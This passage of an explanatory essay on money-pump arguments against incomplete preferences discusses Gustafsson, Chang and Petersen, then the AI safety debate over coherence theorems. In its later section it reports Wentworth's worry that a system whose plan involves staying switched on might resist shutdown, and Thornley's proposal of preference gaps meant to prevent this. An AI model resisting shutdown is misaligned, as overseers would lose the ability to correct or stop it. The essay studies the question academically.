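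This seems too strict for someone who is certain that she would pick B, perhaps because she always chooses the theatre in such cases. Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what she expects. He suspects that the objection appeals to people because they think it would be irrational for her to break her habit, a view that conflicts with separability. The reply is not entirely convincing, because a person can be certain of what she will do without being obliged to do it, and backward induction normally relies on such predictions.

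An agent who knows that all three offers are coming can avoid Peterson's money pump by keeping her first ticket. Under Peterson's rules, she compares only the ticket she holds with the one she is offered, so Gustafsson is right that the case for permitting the first swap assumes myopic choice.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Caution does not protect the agent in every case. Let B- be the play ticket less a dollar, and suppose she must decide whether to choose later between A- and B or between A and B-. Whichever she picks, she might end up a dollar worse off than she could have been. But she might also end up with A or B, so this is still only a permitting pump.

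Gustafsson uses four offers to force a loss, and the agent knows all of them in advance. The agent starts with A, and trading stops as soon as she accepts an offer. A-- is the concert ticket less two dollars.

| Step | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She gets A- | She goes to step 2 |
| 2 | She gets A-- | She goes to step 3 |
| 3 | She gets B | She goes to step 4 |
| 4 | She gets B- | She keeps A |

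She always prefers paying less for the same ticket, but a dollar or two does not close her gap between the concert and the play. She reasons backward:

- At step 4 she has no preference between A and B-, so she might choose either.
- At step 3 she can have B for certain. Refusing might leave her with B-, which is a dollar worse, and could get her nothing she prefers to B. She would accept B.
- At step 2 she therefore expects to get B if she refuses. She has no preference between A-- and B, so she might choose either.
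- At step 1 she can have A-. Refusing might leave her with A--, which is a dollar worse, and could get her nothing she prefers to A-. She accepts A-.

She has paid a dollar for a ticket she would have kept by refusing every offer. If the trader added more rounds before these four, he could get her to pay a large sum just to make him go away. A myopic agent would not pay at step 1, because she would see only an offer to pay a dollar for the ticket she already holds.

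Critics of backward induction often object that it assumes an agent would stay rational even at steps she could reach only by being irrational. Gustafsson avoids this assumption by starting from the supposition that the agent could reach all four steps rationally. The reasoning above would then make it irrational to refuse at step 3, so she could not rationally reach step 4. He argues in the same way that she could not rationally reach step 3 or step 2, so she accepts the first offer.

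The argument has several other assumptions:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- Preferences that would force such a payment in some possible situation are irrational, and an agent could possibly face these four offers.
- If a gap survives a souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other.
- If an agent with rational preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of the choices is irrational.
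- Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later.
- Decision-tree separability holds.

Separability matters most because the whole argument depends on the agent being free to take B- after refusing B. She pays a dollar at step 1 because she might pay two at step 2. She might pay two only because she expects to accept B at step 3, and she would have to accept B only because she might take B- at step 4.

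Chang's constraint removes that freedom by forbidding the agent to choose anything worse than an option she has passed up. She therefore keeps A at step 4. At step 3 she can take B or continue to step 4 and keep A. At step 2 she may not take A--, because she has already refused A-. Refusing A- at step 1 therefore leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A-, and A is better, so she refuses and pays nothing.

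### Petersen's choice rule

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this kind of escape into a general rule. He calls an agent invulnerable if no forcing or permitting pump can lead her to a sure loss or make her miss a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every later choice she might face. She may follow a plan if it passes two tests:

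1. Among the plans still open to her, it survives a process of elimination. She strikes out every plan that she likes less than another, then any plan that she regards as exactly as good as one she has struck out, and so on.
2. It was not already worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point.

The process of elimination comes from Richard Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Petersen adds the reference to the past, which acts as a tie-breaker and never requires the agent to choose something she likes less than another available option.

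In the Precaution Money Pump, A and B are the only outcomes that are not worse than another available outcome, so the agent starts with a plan that ends in one of them. If she reaches step 4, neither A nor B- is worse than anything she can still get. But B- was worse than B, which was available at the start, so she keeps A.

Petersen proves that when an agent knows what choices lie ahead, the rule never leads her to an outcome worse than another she could have reached. It also keeps open every outcome that survives the elimination, so she does not have to fill the gaps in her preferences in advance. A plan that is acceptable at the start stays acceptable as she carries it out. He extends these results to uncertain events. If she looks ahead and chooses the best plan at each point, he has to assume that the chance of an event does not depend on what she plans to do after it. He does not need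 this assumption if she uses backward induction.

Petersen's rule requires more of an agent than Chang's constraint does. Suppose she holds A and knows that she can swap it for B and then swap B for A+, the concert ticket plus a dollar. Chang's constraint allows her to stay with A, because she has not passed up anything better. Under Petersen's rule, she should not end with A, since she could have A+. But Chang's constraint works without foresight, whereas Petersen needs a separate version of his rule for offers that the agent had never considered. Under that version, she should not pick something worse than an option she knew she could have had. For Peterson's surprise offers, this has much the same effect as Chang's constraint.

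Gustafsson's sunk-cost objection therefore applies to both. At step 4, B is no longer available, and Petersen does not explain why its absence should still count against B-. He proves that a rule can protect agents with gaps, but not that they would be irrational to break it. What rationality requires still depends on whether separability is true. But the proof refutes the claim that agents with gaps are bound to lose, which has been the more important claim in the debate about AI.

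### The dispute over AI

Writers on AI safety have often predicted that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because a system that did not would sometimes lose things and get nothing in return, and a competent system would avoid this. They call the results that support this prediction "coherence theorems". *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still gives these theorems as one reason to expect utility maximizers.

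Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that no theorem shows this. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy completeness and the three other axioms, and it does not mention losses. Thornley thinks a system with gaps could avoid losses by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has turned down, which is Chang's constraint applied to preferences. If the system looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive, this policy never makes it choose against a strict preference. Suppose the policy made it choose C over B, although it preferred B. The policy rules out B only if the system has turned down some option A that it prefers to B. The system would then prefer A to C as well, and if it had looked ahead, it would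 not have turned down A for a choice between B and C.

Gustafsson replied with the same sunk-cost objection. The objection matters to whether the policy is rational, but it matters less to how AI systems will behave, since designers could build a system that follows the policy even if it is irrational.

Thornley wants AI systems to have gaps in their preferences between being shut down at different times, so that they would not pay to prevent or hasten a shutdown. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that such gaps would not last. They imagine sharing a pizza and accepting a trade only if both prefer the new topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can get stuck with mushroom because Wentworth vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy and Lorell vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. If each gives up his veto with a suitable probability, they get anchovy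 as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. They conclude that a system with gaps has a reason to complete its preferences in advance.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the pair ignore future offers while trading but consider them when making the agreement. Thornley's reply relies on this difference. His Caprice Rule uses several utility functions to represent a system with gaps, and forbids a series of trades if another available series is at least as good on all of those functions and better on at least one. The system may choose arbitrarily among the rest. Under this rule, the pair would accept anchovy if they knew that a pepperoni offer was coming, and they would need no agreement. If they did not know, they would not notice what they had missed and so would have no reason to change. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still be unsure which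 offers it will get. Thornley thinks the agent can then treat accepting anchovy as a gamble on getting pepperoni later, and compare that gamble with keeping the mushroom.

Another worry is that a system following such a rule would soon act as if its preferences were complete, because each option it turns down limits what it may choose later. Thornley concedes that this could happen, though perhaps only after a very long time. But the rule does not always have this effect. A system could swap a concert ticket for a play ticket, swap back, and then refuse the play ticket plus a dollar. A system indifferent between the plain tickets would have to accept the extra dollar. Petersen also proves that the process has a limit when unforeseen options appear. If all concert tickets are comparable with each other, and all play tickets are comparable with each other, but no concert ticket is comparable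 with any play ticket, then the best concert ticket and the best play ticket both remain permissible, however many offers arrive.

Wentworth was more concerned with what a system does once it has picked a plan. If the plan involves staying switched on, the system might resist anyone who tries to shut it down. Petersen agrees that his rule alone would not prevent this, and Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to do so. Thornley also admits that a system may have no reason to preserve its gaps, since closing one need not lead it to choose anything it now disprefers. This is a more serious problem for his proposal than the money pumps, because a system could close its gaps even if it were never at risk of a loss.

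Evidence about existing systems does not settle the matter. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises a finding by Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, that larger language models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues count completeness as part of what makes preferences "coherent". But only a test that includes soured options could distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. Training may also hide gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for collecting data by making people state a preference between every pair of answers, even pairs they find incomparable. If models turn out to have complete preferences, this kind of training could be the cause, rather than a money pump.

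### Other axioms and risk

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so if his argument for completeness fails, they fail too as they stand. The axioms could still be true, and an agent with incomplete preferences would still need some way to choose under risk.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of two envelopes gets the concert ticket and which gets the play ticket, and someone then adds a dollar to the left envelope. Both envelopes offer the same chance of each ticket, but the left one also has the dollar. Yet however the coin lands, the agent does not prefer the contents of the left envelope to those of the right, because she has no preference between the tickets even when one comes with an extra dollar. Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer the left envelope, while Statewise Maximality permits her to take the right. In *Stochastic Dominance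 for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that she should prefer the left envelope, and their argument does not depend on whether she is vulnerable to a money pump.
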